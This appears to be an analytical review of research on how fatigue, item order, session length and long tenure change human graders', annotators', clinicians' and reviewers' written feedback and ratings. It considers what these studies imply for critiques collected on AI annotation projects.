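By the 50th copy of an assignment, a grader knows the common mistakes and may catch ones they missed in the first ten. Later scores would then be lower because they were more accurate. KQED's *How the First Letter of Your Last Name Can Affect Your Grades* mentions this possibility and another, that graders may become stricter after giving a string of A's.

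Pei and colleagues counted students' complaints to try to rule out the possibility that graders had become better at finding faults. They searched students' replies for words such as "regrade" and "score", and checked 50 replies by hand to confirm that the search mostly worked. Students at positions 51–60 in the grading order were 0.32 percentage points more likely to request a regrade than those in the first ten, and 0.34 points more likely to ask a question. They conclude that grading got worse.

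That conclusion is too strong. Students complain about low grades even when the grades are fair, so stricter and more accurate grading could also produce more complaints. The paper says that the analysis controlled for scores, but its table of results for complaints lists every control except scores.

The study's definition of position creates a second problem. If a grader changed a grade, Pei and colleagues used the time of the latest change to determine the submission's position. Suppose a student whose submission was graded third complains on Friday and gets two more points. Her submission now counts as the last one graded, so her complaint counts toward the end of the queue. Successful complaints would therefore cluster there even if graders never tired.

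The surname comparison avoids most of this problem because a complaint can't change a student's name, but its results are weaker. Under alphabetical grading, A–E students were 0.03 percentage points less likely to request a regrade, but U–Z students were not clearly more likely to. Complaints therefore give some evidence that early grading is better, but little that grading gets steadily worse. A much better test would be to have a second grader re-mark a sample of early and late work without knowing which was which.

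A drop in politeness is harder to attribute to better fault-finding, since a grader can find more mistakes without becoming ruder. However, the politeness model gave a high score to "Hi, really great reflection, thanks!", and a grader in a hurry may leave out the "Hi" and the "thanks" without ill will.

For AI projects, the study is useful evidence that tone can change over a run of similar work. It is weaker evidence about fatigue, because it recorded the order of grading but not the breaks, and a queue of 60 could take one evening or a week. It also didn't measure the length or specificity of comments. Most submissions had no comment, so graders who commented only on the worst work late in the queue would look more negative even if the way they wrote hadn't changed. Annotators who must critique every response can't be selective in this way. They also see a new request each time, so they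 have less chance to learn one assignment's common mistakes.

### Essay raters and their comments

Mahshanian and Shahnazari (2020), in *The effect of raters fatigue on scoring EFL writing tasks*, studied a task much closer to an annotation session. Four experienced English teachers in Iran each marked 28 essays in about three hours without a break. They scored every essay from 0 to 9, underlined good and bad passages and explained each choice. The students were of similar ability, and all wrote about home schooling.

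| Essays in order of marking | Comments per essay | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 21.6 | 4.7 |
| 5–8 | 18.3 | 5.2 |
| 9–12 | 18.6 | 4.8 |
| 13–16 | 17.9 | 5.0 |
| 17–20 | 16.1 | 6.7 |
| 21–24 | 15.6 | 5.7 |
| 25–28 | 14.3 | 7.0 |

The raters wrote a third fewer comments on the last four essays they read than on the first four. Differences between the essays can't easily explain this, because two raters read them in the opposite order from the other two, so the first four essays for one pair were the last four for the other.

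Nearly half of the fall in comments came between the first four essays and the next four, within the first hour. That looks more like raters settling into a routine than getting tired. The number of comments then barely changed until the 16th essay, after which it fell again. Fatigue is a more plausible cause of this second decline. In interviews, all four raters reported tired eyes, poor concentration, unwillingness to write more and marking faster than normal. Three also said fatigue had made them more lenient, but the interview question suggested that answer by asking whether it had.

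Scores rose as the number of comments fell, the opposite of what happened on Canvas. Mahshanian and Shahnazari argue that most comments pointed out faults and the raters based their scores on them, so raters who noted fewer faults gave higher scores. Essays with more comments did have lower scores, with a correlation of −0.69. If AI annotators work the same way, a tired one would write shorter critiques and rate responses too highly.

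Four raters are too few to say how large the effect would be elsewhere, and the session had no break, so the study couldn't test for recovery. The number of comments fell even though the raters were offered higher pay, a choice of classes and a gift card for accurate scoring. Comment counts also don't measure wording, which researchers have studied more closely in emergency physicians' notes.

Fatigue may affect written comments before it affects scores. Mahshanian and Shahnazari describe an earlier study by Drave in which three raters scored essays on a computer for four hours. The raters said they were tired, but their scores showed no sign of it. They only had to choose a number from 1 to 5, which takes far less effort than explaining the choice. If that is why the scores seemed unaffected, a project that checks only ratings could miss a decline in critiques.

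Research on questionnaires has found a similar pattern. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2009 web-survey experiment by Galesic and Bosnjak as evidence that people satisfice, or settle for good-enough answers, more in longer surveys. In that experiment, respondents gave quicker, shorter and more uniform answers to later questions, including open-ended ones. On AI projects that set a minimum length for written feedback, padding would hide some of this shortening.

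### Order effects in ratings and labels

Beck and colleagues looked for a similar decline in labelling. They had 908 Americans each judge a batch of 50 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Near the start of the batch, annotators labelled roughly 30% of tweets as hate speech. The 50th tweet was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to get that label, and 4.5 points less likely to get the offensive-language label.

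Fatigue is one possible explanation, since answering "no" may take less thought than deciding that a tweet is hateful. Another is that after annotators have read dozens of insults, the next one seems mild to them. Four of the task's five versions had 100 screens, and the fifth had 50. The effect was no stronger in the versions with more screens, which is slight evidence against fatigue.

The effect is also less certain than you would expect from the number of labels. About 15 people judged each tweet, but they all saw it at the same position in the batch. If milder tweets happened to be near the end of several batches, the labels would show a decline even if nobody's judgment changed. Beck and colleagues acknowledge this, and Beck again calls the effect small in *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), adding that annotation researchers have rarely studied speeding or straightlining (giving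 the same answer repeatedly).

Contrast with the previous item leaves a different pattern. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, tested whether a worker's last rating helps predict the next one, after allowing for the item's true quality:

$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 Y_{t-1} + \beta_2\,\text{Gold} + \eta$$

Y is the rating, Gold is an expert's rating or the average of many workers' ratings, and η is random noise. If the previous rating doesn't affect the current one, β₁ is zero. A negative β₁ suggests that workers are contrasting each item with the one before, or that they believe a "yes" is due after several "no"s. A positive β₁ means that ratings drift towards the previous rating.

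Mathur and colleagues found that, in two tasks with yes-or-no answers, reliable workers tended to switch away from their previous answer. When workers rated translations on a 100-point scale, their scores moved towards the previous score instead. The regression coefficient on the previous score (β₁) was 0.03 for reliable workers and 0.19 for workers whose ratings had failed quality checks.

Each translation task had 100 items, so Mathur and colleagues could also track how the influence of the previous answer (β₁) changed during a task. Among reliable workers, β₁ fell from 0.044 in the first third to 0.015 in the last. It should have risen if tired workers were relying on their previous answer to save effort. It was probably higher at the start because workers were still learning how to use the scale. Among the rejected workers, the effect never faded, which fits satisficing (doing just enough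 to get by) better than fatigue.

Averaging several annotators' scores doesn't remove order effects if they all see the items in the same order. Translations that followed a good one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a bad one, and the gap was still 0.12 after averaging scores from 15 workers. Giving each annotator a different random order would let these errors cancel out.

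### Long sessions at Microsoft

Microsoft's data come closest to the working conditions of long annotation projects. *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) studied trained judges who rated web pages for Bing. Microsoft paid them by the hour, so they gained little by rushing. The study defined a session as a stretch of work without a break of more than an hour.

Scores rose by about 1.1 points out of 100 for each hour of a session. Consecutive scores also became more alike, and judges spent 0.16 seconds less on each successive label. Practice could explain the speed, but not why scores for different pages became more similar. Thomas and colleagues suspect that tired judges assume a page is adequate instead of checking it. An annotator who did this with chat responses might write "clear and helpful" more often as the day went on.

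Familiarity may also have contributed. Each time a judge saw another page from the same website, they scored it about half a point higher. Annotators who read hundreds of responses from one chat model could also get used to its style, and a night's sleep wouldn't necessarily reverse that.

The time of day affected scores more than an hour of work did. Average scores ranged from 3.8 points below the overall mean to 2.7 above it, and were lowest between two and six in the morning. Scores rose during daytime sessions, especially near the start and end of the working day, but fell during sessions late at night. A project that averaged day and night shifts could therefore find almost no effect of session length, even if judges' scores were changing during both.

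Scores differed even more between judges. After allowing for session length, individual judges' typical scores ranged from 7 to 79, and the middle half of judges spanned 13 points. Researchers can see a change of one point an hour only if they compare each judge's scores with that same judge's other scores and know when each session began.

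## What tired doctors' notes show

Hospitals keep the records needed for such a comparison. Emergency doctors write a note about every patient, under time pressure, and the software records who wrote it and when. The timestamps show which doctors have worked most of the week and which have just come back from several days off. A note is also closer to a critique than a grade or label, because the doctor must describe a case in prose and explain a judgment about it.

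In *Clinical Notes Reveal Physician Fatigue* (2023), Hsu, Obermeyer and Tan looked for signs of tiredness in the wording of doctors' notes from 129,228 consecutive visits to one American emergency department between 2010 and 2012. Sixty doctors wrote the notes over 11,592 shifts.

### Spotting a heavy week from the wording

Hsu and colleagues compared high-workload doctors, who had worked at least four of the previous six days, with low-workload doctors, who were on their first shift in a week. Seeing simpler patients would by itself have changed the high-workload doctors' notes, but the two groups' patients were similar in age, sex and race. Only 10 of 154 presenting complaints, such as back pain, were significantly more common in one group, and about eight would be expected to differ that much by chance.

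From these extremes they took 44,556 notes, half from each group, trained a model on about three-quarters of them and tested it on the rest. The model was a logistic regression:

$$P(\text{high workload}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\cdots+\beta_kx_k)}}$$

Each x is a feature of the note and each β is the weight the model learned for it. The features included length, reading difficulty, the share of words in categories such as pronouns, and how predictable the text was to GPT-2, a small language model given extra training on the hospital's notes.

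The model's AUC was 60.1%, meaning that for two notes picked at random, one from each group, it had a 60.1% chance of giving the high-workload doctor's note the higher score. Guessing would get 50% and a perfect model 100%, so this is a weak result, and nobody could use the model to tell whether a particular note came from a tired doctor.

Predictability had the largest weight. With the other features held fixed, a note one standard deviation more predictable had 31% higher odds of coming from a high-workload doctor. The features' separate correlations with high workload were all small:

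| Feature | Correlation with high workload |
|---|---|
| Unpredictability | −0.092 |
| "Insight" words, such as "think" and "believe" | −0.090 |
| "Certainty" words, such as "clear" and "never" | +0.075 |
| First-person singular pronouns | −0.070 |
| Reading difficulty | −0.050 |
| "Anger" words, such as "threat" and "assault" | +0.025 |
| Length | −0.014 |

Hsu and colleagues suggest that tired doctors may see patients in a more generic way. That would fit the fall in "I think" and "I believe", which often introduce a doctor's own reasoning. The rise in certainty words may reflect more stock phrases rather than more confidence, because the certainty list includes "clear" and "apparent", which appear in phrases such as "lungs clear" and "no apparent distress". The anger list includes "lying", which in a hospital usually describes someone in a bed, so it can't be used to judge tone.

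Length hardly changed. A study that only counted words would have found almost nothing.

### Is the score measuring fatigue?

A model that identifies heavy weeks from doctors' notes might be detecting something other than tiredness, so Hsu and colleagues checked its scores against three measures not used in training. Scores were higher for notes written on overnight shifts, in weeks when the doctor's starting times were more irregular, and after the doctor had seen more patients that day.

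These relationships are statistically clear but very small. Moving from the lowest score, 0, to the highest, 1, corresponds to only 1.1 more patients already seen and a 5 percentage point higher chance that the note came from the overnight shift. Of the three measures, the number of patients already seen is the closest to an annotator's position in a session, so this is weak evidence about fatigue within a session.

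The 60.1% may also partly reflect differences between doctors. Hsu and colleagues divided the notes by patient, so all 60 doctors appear in both the training and the test data. If doctors who work many shifts write more formulaically than those who work few, the model could beat chance even if nobody ever got tired.

The later checks compare each doctor's notes with the same doctor's other notes and adjust for the time and the patient. The score still tracked workload, but a score of 1 corresponded to only 0.4 more days worked that week than a score of 0, while the groups the model learned to separate were at least four days apart. Much of the model's success therefore probably came from differences between doctors or their schedules, though some seems to come from changes within the same doctor.

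Hsu and colleagues argue that a weak classifier can still be a good measure of fatigue. Workload is only one cause of tiredness. Suppose a doctor slept badly before her first shift in a week and writes like someone on her fifth. The model labels her high-workload, which is wrong about her schedule but right about her state. In simplified form, let Y be workload, Δ every other cause of tiredness, and Y + Δ the total tiredness that affects the note. If Y and Δ are unrelated, the best prediction of workload from the note is:

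$$\hat{Y} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)+\mathrm{Var}(\Delta)}\,(Y+\Delta)$$

If Δ varies three times as much as Y, the prediction has a correlation of only 0.5 with workload but follows total tiredness perfectly.

The argument is sound but incomplete, since wording also depends on the patient. Hsu and colleagues drop this influence, X, from the prediction because it is unrelated to workload, but they keep Δ, which is also unrelated to workload. If they kept X, the same algebra would make the score proportional to Y + Δ + X, and a patient with a routine story would raise it just as a bad night would. The model includes the presenting complaint, which removes some of this influence, but two patients with chest pain can have very different histories.

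A high fatigue score doesn't necessarily mean that the doctor was tired. Hsu and colleagues found that doctors' workloads did not vary with patients' race, but notes about Hispanic patients scored higher than notes about white patients, by nearly four times the difference between overnight and other notes. For Black patients, the gap was more than twice the overnight difference. Hsu and colleagues suggest that doctors may pay less attention to these patients, but the patients' cases may also differ in ways that the list of complaints misses.

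### Heart-attack tests

The most striking result concerns doctors' decisions about whom to test for a heart attack. These tests are expensive and often invasive, so doctors should order them for patients who are likely to need them. Among 1,017 tested patients, the yield, or share of tests that found a heart attack, was 18% lower in relative terms for each standard deviation increase in predicted fatigue. If 15 tests in 100 usually found a heart attack, about 12 would do so when predicted fatigue was one standard deviation higher. The study later appeared in Nature Communications, and the University of Chicago's *Can a Doctor’s Notes Reveal When They’re Tired?* gives the fall as 19%.

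The estimate is very imprecise, with a standard error nearly half its size and a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 35%. The number of days a doctor had worked showed no clear relation to yield, and Hsu and colleagues take this as a sign that their score is the better measure of fatigue. But that estimate was imprecise too. Four extra days of work went with a yield 2.5 percentage points lower, with a margin of error from 9.5 points lower to 4.6 points higher.

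Differences between patients could also explain the result. A low-risk patient with ordinary chest pain is likely to get a predictable note and a negative test, however rested the doctor is. The analysis adjusted for age, sex, race and complaint but not for each patient's medical risk. Yield also covers only the patients whom doctors chose to test, so it can't show whether tired doctors missed more heart attacks.

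### Notes written by a language model

Hsu and colleagues also had a language model write the history section of 1,471 notes. In their abstract, they report that the generated text had 17% higher predicted fatigue than real notes, but in the body of the preprint they give the figure as 74%, as does the University of Chicago. The results table supports the larger figure, with the generated histories 8% above the average note and the real ones 66% below it, a difference of 74 percentage points.

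These figures are probably hundredths of a standard deviation, which would make the gap about three-quarters of a standard deviation. They can't be ordinary percentages, because another batch of generated histories scored 189% above average, which is impossible for a probability that averages about a half.

The test was close to circular, because the same GPT-2 model wrote the histories and measured how predictable they were. A language model writes by choosing words to which it assigns a high probability, so its own text will nearly always score as predictable. The batch at 189% came from always taking the most likely next word, and the batch at 8% from drawing words at random according to their probabilities. This one software setting therefore mattered more than the difference between GPT-2 and the doctors. GPT-2 also had to invent the history without any record of the consultation, whereas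 the AI scribes now in hospitals draft notes from the conversation itself.

This result matters for annotation projects because annotators who start pasting in text from a chatbot will probably submit more predictable critiques, even if they are wide awake. A researcher who used predictability to measure fatigue would wrongly conclude that they were tired.

### Copying, templates and billing rules

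Doctors also write formulaic notes because their software makes it easy. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* (Rule, Bedrick and colleagues, 2021) studied 2.7 million notes from one medical centre in Oregon. Between 2009 and 2018, the median note grew from 401 words to 642, and the median share of text repeated from the same author's previous note on the patient rose from 47.9% to 58.8%. In 2018, doctors typed 29% of the text, copied 15%, and used templates for the other 56%.

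Fatigue is a poor explanation for a trend like this, because it can't build up steadily for ten years and a tired doctor has little reason to write more. Part of the growth came from a change of staff, as clinicians' notes were 1.8% longer for each year later that they started. After adjusting for this and for the type of visit, Rule and colleagues estimated growth at 2.4% a year, or about 24% over the nine years, compared with 60% overall. Trainees' notes were 26% longer than those of other staff but 7 percentage points less repetitive, so longer notes aren't always more repetitive.

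Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, found even faster growth in a Pennsylvania health system. They counted text as duplicate if a run of ten words had already appeared in the patient's record. The duplicate share of text rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. Some of that rise may be an artefact, because their data began in 2015 and they could not detect text copied from 2014. The hospitals also changed their inpatient software partway through.

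Just under half of the duplicate text came from a different author. Steinkamp and colleagues regard copying as a sensible response to software that requires a new document for every visit and has no shared page for doctors to update. Duplication was highest in notes that staff had to keep comprehensive and rewrite daily, and lower in notes on single events, such as an operation.

Until 2023, billing rules for American emergency departments also set numerical standards that encouraged copying and "rote box-checking", according to *Evaluating Billing Code Distributions in the Emergency Department*. A doctor could meet such standards with text that gave a colleague no information. Relaxing a rule may not change habits quickly. *Physician Electronic Health Record Use* found that among 18,392 doctors, documentation time fell by only 7 to 16 seconds per visit when similar rules for office visits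 changed in 2021.

New readers and new tools can also change notes. Cancer specialists' progress notes grew by about 500 characters after patients gained access to them, according to *Open notes sounds great, but will a provider’s documentation change?* *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found that AI scribes shortened notes by 690 characters, but *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* reports studies in which notes got longer.

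None of these causes rules out fatigue, which may even work through them. A doctor at the end of a hard week may insert a template where she would normally write three sentences of her own. Hsu and colleagues removed the text that the system generated at the start and end of each note, but they didn't separate typed text from templates in the rest. Separating them would require logs like those Rule and colleagues had for 2017 and 2018, which recorded how each character got into the note. If typed text makes up less of the note but stays as specific, the doctor is relying more on templates. Greater use of templates wouldn't explain why the typed text itself became vaguer.

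### Radiology reports late in a shift

Radiologists write reports on scans, and in teaching hospitals a senior colleague corrects what trainees write. The corrections give a measure of quality for every report. At University Hospital Basel, Jan Vosshenrich's team used 117,402 trainee reports to see whether seniors changed more as the day went on. As RSNA's *Study Shows Fatigue Affects Quality of Radiology Resident Reporting* explains, they compared the words in each draft A with those in the final version B:

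$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{different words in both } A \text{ and } B}{\text{different words in either } A \text{ or } B}$$

Similarity fell over day and weekend shifts, most steeply on Fridays, from 0.85 at 8 am to 0.69 at 5 pm. It recovered for a while after lunch, and also when a rested trainee joined an on-call shift. If fatigue caused the decline, similarity should recover after a break, which most of the studies of grading and labelling could not test. This recovery isn't conclusive evidence of fatigue, because the team analysed hourly averages, and the mix of trainees, scans and senior editors may also change around lunchtime.

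Similarity is also a rough guide to quality. Suppose a trainee writes "no fracture seen in left wrist". If the senior changes "no" to "undisplaced", the diagnosis changes but similarity is still 0.71. If the senior only rewords the sentence as "left wrist shows no fracture", similarity is lower, at 0.57.

A study in Shanghai that excluded changes of style found the opposite trend. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, examined 8,338 emergency reports by 14 junior radiologists and counted only corrections that could matter to the patient or cause dispute:

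| Part of shift | Reports corrected | Reports per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Day, 8 am–11 am | 28.9% | 30.3 |
| Day, 11 am–4 pm | 22.2% | 23.6 |
| Night, 8 pm–2 am | 22.9% | 30.1 |
| Night, 2 am–8 am | 19.0% | 10.3 |

The radiologists had less to do in the second half of each shift, and the extra time per report may have made up for any tiredness. Both studies also depend on editors who can get tired themselves. The seniors who checked the radiologists' reports were further into their own shifts too, so they may have caught fewer mistakes.

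*Fatigue in radiology*, a review, describes an experiment that avoids the problem. In it, 40 radiologists and trainees looked for fractures in 60 cases before and after a day's work. Their AUC fell from 0.885 to 0.852, meaning that the chance they would rate a broken bone as more suspicious than an intact one fell by about three percentage points. This is a real but modest loss of accuracy for a full working day.

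Only one of these radiology studies measured wording. *What Influences the Way Radiologists Express Themselves in Their Reports?* (2022) analysed 30,227 emergency reports from a French company whose radiologists read scans remotely, mostly at night. Radiologists wrote shorter reports and used fewer different words as they interpreted more scans during a shift. But the type of scan mattered much more. Reports on the abdomen and pelvis averaged 105 words, compared with 54 for bones and muscles. The company scheduled regular breaks and shielded radiologists from phone calls, which may have kept the effect of long shifts small.

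### From patient notes to critiques

The drift towards stock wording is the finding most likely to apply to AI annotation projects. Like doctors, annotators describe a new case every few minutes in a set form, often for a checker who can verify the form more easily than the content. HelpSteer3's prescribed opening and minimum length may encourage filler, much as billing rules did in doctors' notes.

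Copying means something different in medical notes than in annotation. A doctor who copies "allergic to penicillin" from last month's note preserves a fact about the same patient. An annotator who reuses yesterday's sentence is describing a different response, and the sentence will fit both only if it is vague or the responses share a fault. Hospitals can function when half the text in their notes is duplicated, but the same share in a set of critiques would be alarming.

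The size of the effect probably won't transfer to annotators. Emergency shifts last 8 to 12 hours, include nights and involve physical work, while many annotators work at home and can stop when they like. But doctors have a patient in the next room and answer for their mistakes, which may keep them making an effort when an annotator would make less. Hsu and colleagues also mainly compared heavy weeks with light ones, which doesn't match either a single annotation session or months on a project.

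Annotation projects have one advantage over hospitals for studying fatigue. An emergency patient usually gets one main note from one doctor, so it is hard to separate the patient's effect on the note from the effect of the doctor's tiredness. Projects like HelpSteer3 collect several critiques of each response. If a project also recorded working hours, a researcher could compare critiques of the same response by annotators in their first hour and their seventh, after subtracting each person's usual level of predictability. Because the response would be the same, the researcher would not mistake the effect of an easy or routine response for tiredness.

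## How feedback changes over one person's tenure

An annotator who spends six months on one project may change in ways that a few days off won't undo. No public study seems to have followed AI annotators' critiques for that long. The best substitutes are studies of crowd workers who captioned images for months, scientists who reviewed manuscripts for years, and programmers who commented on colleagues' code. The captions stayed accurate but became more repetitive, the manuscript reviews slowly got worse, and the code comments became more useful.

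### Captions stayed true but grew more alike

*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) studied workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. In one task, 2,674 workers marked parts of images and described each part in a short phrase, such as "a dog jumping for a frisbee". They wrote 5.4 million descriptions over nine months. In another task, 2,179 workers wrote roughly 830,000 questions and answers about images over three months.

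Hata and colleagues followed the 657 people who completed at least 100 description tasks and the 128 who completed at least 100 question tasks. They compared the start of each person's tenure with its end, however long it lasted. They counted a description or answer as correct if most of the other workers who checked it said it was true. They measured variety with distinct-2, the share of two-word sequences that are distinct, calculated over two consecutive tasks.

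| | Start of tenure | End of tenure |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions: correct | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Descriptions: distinct-2 | 82.4% | 78.4% |
| Questions: correct | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Questions: distinct-2 | 60.7% | 54.0% |

The share of repeated two-word sequences rose from 17.6% to 21.6%, so there was almost a quarter more repetition by the end. The absolute change was small: a description task contained about 42 two-word sequences, so a 4-point change means 1.7 fewer different ones per task.

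Accuracy scores could hardly have revealed a fall in specificity, because the checkers only judged whether a description was true. "The zebras have stripes", an example from a later part of the study, is true of nearly every picture of zebras. A worker's descriptions could therefore become completely generic without lowering their accuracy score. Hata and colleagues show the work of one person who did this, moving from phrases about the particular image to stock sentences that would suit almost any image.

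One study classified about 7% of description writers and 2% of question writers as satisficers, meaning that their writing was very repetitive. It averaged the variety of each worker's writing over their whole tenure and set the cutoff as far below the group's mean as the most varied worker was above it. If the mean were 80% and the most varied worker scored 95%, anyone below 65% would count as a satisficer. The cutoff therefore depends on a single person's score. The 7% is also only a rough count of repetitive writers, because averaging over the whole tenure can miss someone who wrote well for months and then stopped trying, and it may include people who wrote stock sentences from the first day.

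Most of these annotators also did far less than nine months of full-time work. The median description writer did 349 tasks, which took about 23 hours, or three full-time days. The busiest 1% averaged about 45 eight-hour days of work, but the analysis doesn't report their trend separately.

### A higher bar made workers leave

Workers might have stayed consistent because they had found the lowest acceptable quality early on and kept to it. To test this, Hata and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,134 workers, who answered batches of 58 yes-or-no questions about whether a caption fitted part of an image. Each batch included three questions with known answers, and a worker's rating was the share they got right of the last 30 of these. Some workers needed a rating of 96% and others 70%, and half of each group could see their rating and the threshold.

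If workers did only what the threshold required, those with the 70% threshold should have become careless. They didn't:

| | Could see rating | Couldn't see rating |
|---|---|---|
| 96% threshold | 95.2% correct | 94.2% correct |
| 70% threshold | 93.6% correct | 93.3% correct |

Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The threshold had a much clearer effect on who stayed. Of the 267 people who needed a rating of 96% and could see their rating, 200 stopped working once it fell below the threshold. Almost everyone who fell below a visible 70% threshold kept working, and many raised their rating back above 96%.

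The stricter threshold allowed only one mistake in 30. A worker who usually got 94% right, the average in a pilot study, would have a failing rating more than half the time. Leaving made sense for someone already working near their best. When an annotation project tightens its rules, its average accuracy could likewise improve because the people who struggle with the new rules quit.

The experiment is weaker evidence about writing, because the test questions were deliberately obvious. One question paired the caption "A very tall sailboat" with a picture of a woman in a white dress. Anyone who looked at the picture would get that right, so aiming for 70% would have saved little effort. Someone writing a critique can save effort in many ways, such as by leaving out where a fault is or why it matters.

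### Fourteen years of reviews for one journal

Michael Callaham and Charles McCulloch found a slow decline in the performance of reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, which Callaham edited. Their study, *Longitudinal Trends in the Performance of Scientific Peer Reviewers*, covered 14,808 reviews by 1,499 people, according to TFW's *The Performance of Scientific Peer Reviewers* (2010). An editor scored every review from 1 to 5. The score combined six aspects of a good review, with 3 meaning satisfactory and 5 meaning "hard to improve", according to *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, an earlier study at the same journal.

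Callaham and McCulloch estimated that 92% of reviewers got worse, but the change was small. The publishing consultant Phil Davis gives the average decline as 0.04 points a year, and 0.03 for the best reviewers. Earlier work at the journal had found that editors cared about a difference of half a point. Retraction Watch, a blog about withdrawn papers, reports that the average reviewer would take 12.5 years to fall that far, and that only 3% of those who declined would do so in under five.

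This rate is hard to apply to annotators, who do as much work in a day as these reviewers did in years. Callaham's preliminary analysis, which Raloff describes in *Peer review*, counted about 13 manuscripts per person over the 14 years, or roughly one a year. At 0.04 points a year, an annotator's scores would fall by a trivial 0.02 over a six-month project. A drop of 0.04 points per critique would be absurd, because an annotator would fall from the journal's average of 3.8 to the bottom of the scale within 70 critiques.

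The average decline is also more certain than the claim that 92% of reviewers declined. Each person had only about ten reviews, and scores fell by a few hundredths of a point a year, so ordinary variation between reviews would hide most individual trends. Analysts usually handle such sparse data by pulling each person's estimate towards the group average. If Callaham and McCulloch did this, a small average decline could make nearly everyone's estimated trend negative. About 3% of reviewers improved in the preliminary analysis, compared with 8% in the published study, so the count seems sensitive to the method of calculation.

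They suggest several reasons for the decline, including ageing, outdated knowledge, competing work and lost motivation. They also accept that editors may have come to expect more, which would lower the score of an unchanged review. Ageing seems the least useful explanation for annotation projects, which rarely last long enough for it to matter, but annotators could lose motivation much faster.

In a comment on Retraction Watch, Callaham calls motivation "the key issue" and says he no longer explains his concerns in as much detail as he used to, partly because he is busy and partly because many manuscripts fall into familiar categories. His feedback has become less specific even though he still knows what is wrong with the work. This is one person's account, but other reviewers also say their reviews have become shorter and more focused on large issues.

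*Time and experience are no friends of peer review* (Reisz, 2010) quotes Julian Davis, a former journal editor, who found that new reviewers sometimes gave more detail while experienced ones "focus on the bigger picture". A journal may not lose much from this change, since an editor deciding whether to publish may need only the big picture. A developer training a model to revise responses also needs the details, so a shorter critique could be worse for that purpose even if it shows better judgment.

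Callaham also acknowledges that senior scientists hand reviews to junior colleagues, usually without telling the journal. Some of the decline may therefore come from someone else writing under the same name. Annotators can do something similar by sharing an account or pasting in a chatbot's text, and this could not be detected from an identifier in the data.

### How turnover hides a decline

The journal's average score stayed flat throughout the 14 years because new reviewers arrived with higher scores than those who left. A small example shows how this works. Imagine a pool of 100 reviewers in which everyone starts at 4.00, loses 0.04 points a year and leaves after ten years. Ten people leave each year and ten join:

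| Years already served | Number of people | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 10 | 3.88 |
| 6 | 10 | 3.76 |
| 9 | 10 | 3.64 |
| Whole pool, including the years not shown | 100 | 3.82 |

The following year, the table looks exactly the same. Everyone who stayed has got worse, but the average is still 3.82. More generally, if a share q of the pool leaves each year, those who stay lose d points, newcomers score N and leavers score L, then:

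$$\text{change in average} = q(N-L) - (1-q)d$$

In the example, newcomers score 0.36 points more than leavers, so the average changes by 0.1 × 0.36 − 0.9 × 0.04 = 0. Faster turnover can hide a steeper fall. If half the pool left each year and the gap between newcomers and leavers were still 0.36, everyone who stayed could lose 0.36 points a year without changing the average.

Kuznetsov and colleagues found no consistent decline in the median quality of reviews at large AI conferences. However, submissions grew quickly and the group of reviewers changed, so the median doesn't show whether the people who returned each year got better or worse.

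The opposite mistake is survivorship bias, in which weaker annotators leave and those who remain seem to have improved. Suppose three annotators consistently write critiques worth 4, 3 and 2 points. The weakest leaves after a month and the next weakest after two. The monthly average rises from 3 to 3.5 and then to 4, even though nobody's writing has changed.

The study of captions avoids both problems in its main comparison because the same people appear at the start and the end. It leaves out the three-quarters of description writers who did fewer than 100 tasks, some of whom may have left because their work was getting worse. But the remaining quarter wrote 94.5% of the descriptions, so the results still cover most of the data.

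Selection can also create a false decline. Callaham's journal preferred reviewers with good scores, and some people's first scores were probably lucky. Editors would have invited those people back, and their later scores would have fallen towards their usual level without any loss of skill or effort. This should produce one early drop, which would look like a steep yearly decline in people who served only briefly. Callaham and McCulloch found no link between length of service and rate of decline, so luck probably doesn't explain most of the decline.

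### Code reviewers get better, for about a year

Before a software team accepts a change to its program, other programmers usually read it and comment on particular lines. *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, by Bosu, Greiler and Bird, is the largest study of how such comments vary with experience, covering 1.5 million comments on five Microsoft products. The researchers interviewed programmers about which comments had helped, then trained a classifier to recognise useful ones. The classifier's most important input was whether the change's author later edited the code within one line of the comment.

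For four of the five products, the share of useful comments rose during a reviewer's first year at the company and then levelled off:

| Product | New employees | After the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Azure | 60% | 66% |
| Bing | 62% | 67% |
| Visual Studio | 60% | 70% |
| Office | 60% | 68% |

For the fifth, the Exchange email server, the share moved between 60% and 65% without a clear trend. Knowing the particular file made far more difference than the first year of experience, although Bosu and colleagues call the first-year improvement dramatic. Among people reviewing a file for the first time, 32% to 37% of comments were useful, compared with 65% to 71% among those who had reviewed it before. The benefit levelled off after about five reviews of the same file.

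Part of the first-year improvement may come from how the study defined usefulness. New employees ask more questions to understand the code, and the interviewees didn't count these as useful. A newcomer who stops asking them will seem to improve even if her other comments stay the same. Survivorship may also play a part, since the analysis grouped comments by the reviewer's time at Microsoft and didn't report following the same people from year to year. If weak reviewers left early, the average for longer-serving staff would rise even if no one improved.

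Feedback can also become more useful without becoming more specific. Microsoft's software attaches each comment to highlighted code, so even a vague comment has an exact location. *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation* (Lin, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2024) includes two comments from reviewers with different levels of experience. A reviewer with almost no history on a project suggested that a dot would look better than a semicolon in some messages. Another, who knew the relevant code well, pointed out that a line would crash if a value was missing. Both comments are specific, but only the second prevents a failure. Experience may change what reviewers notice more than how precisely they describe it.

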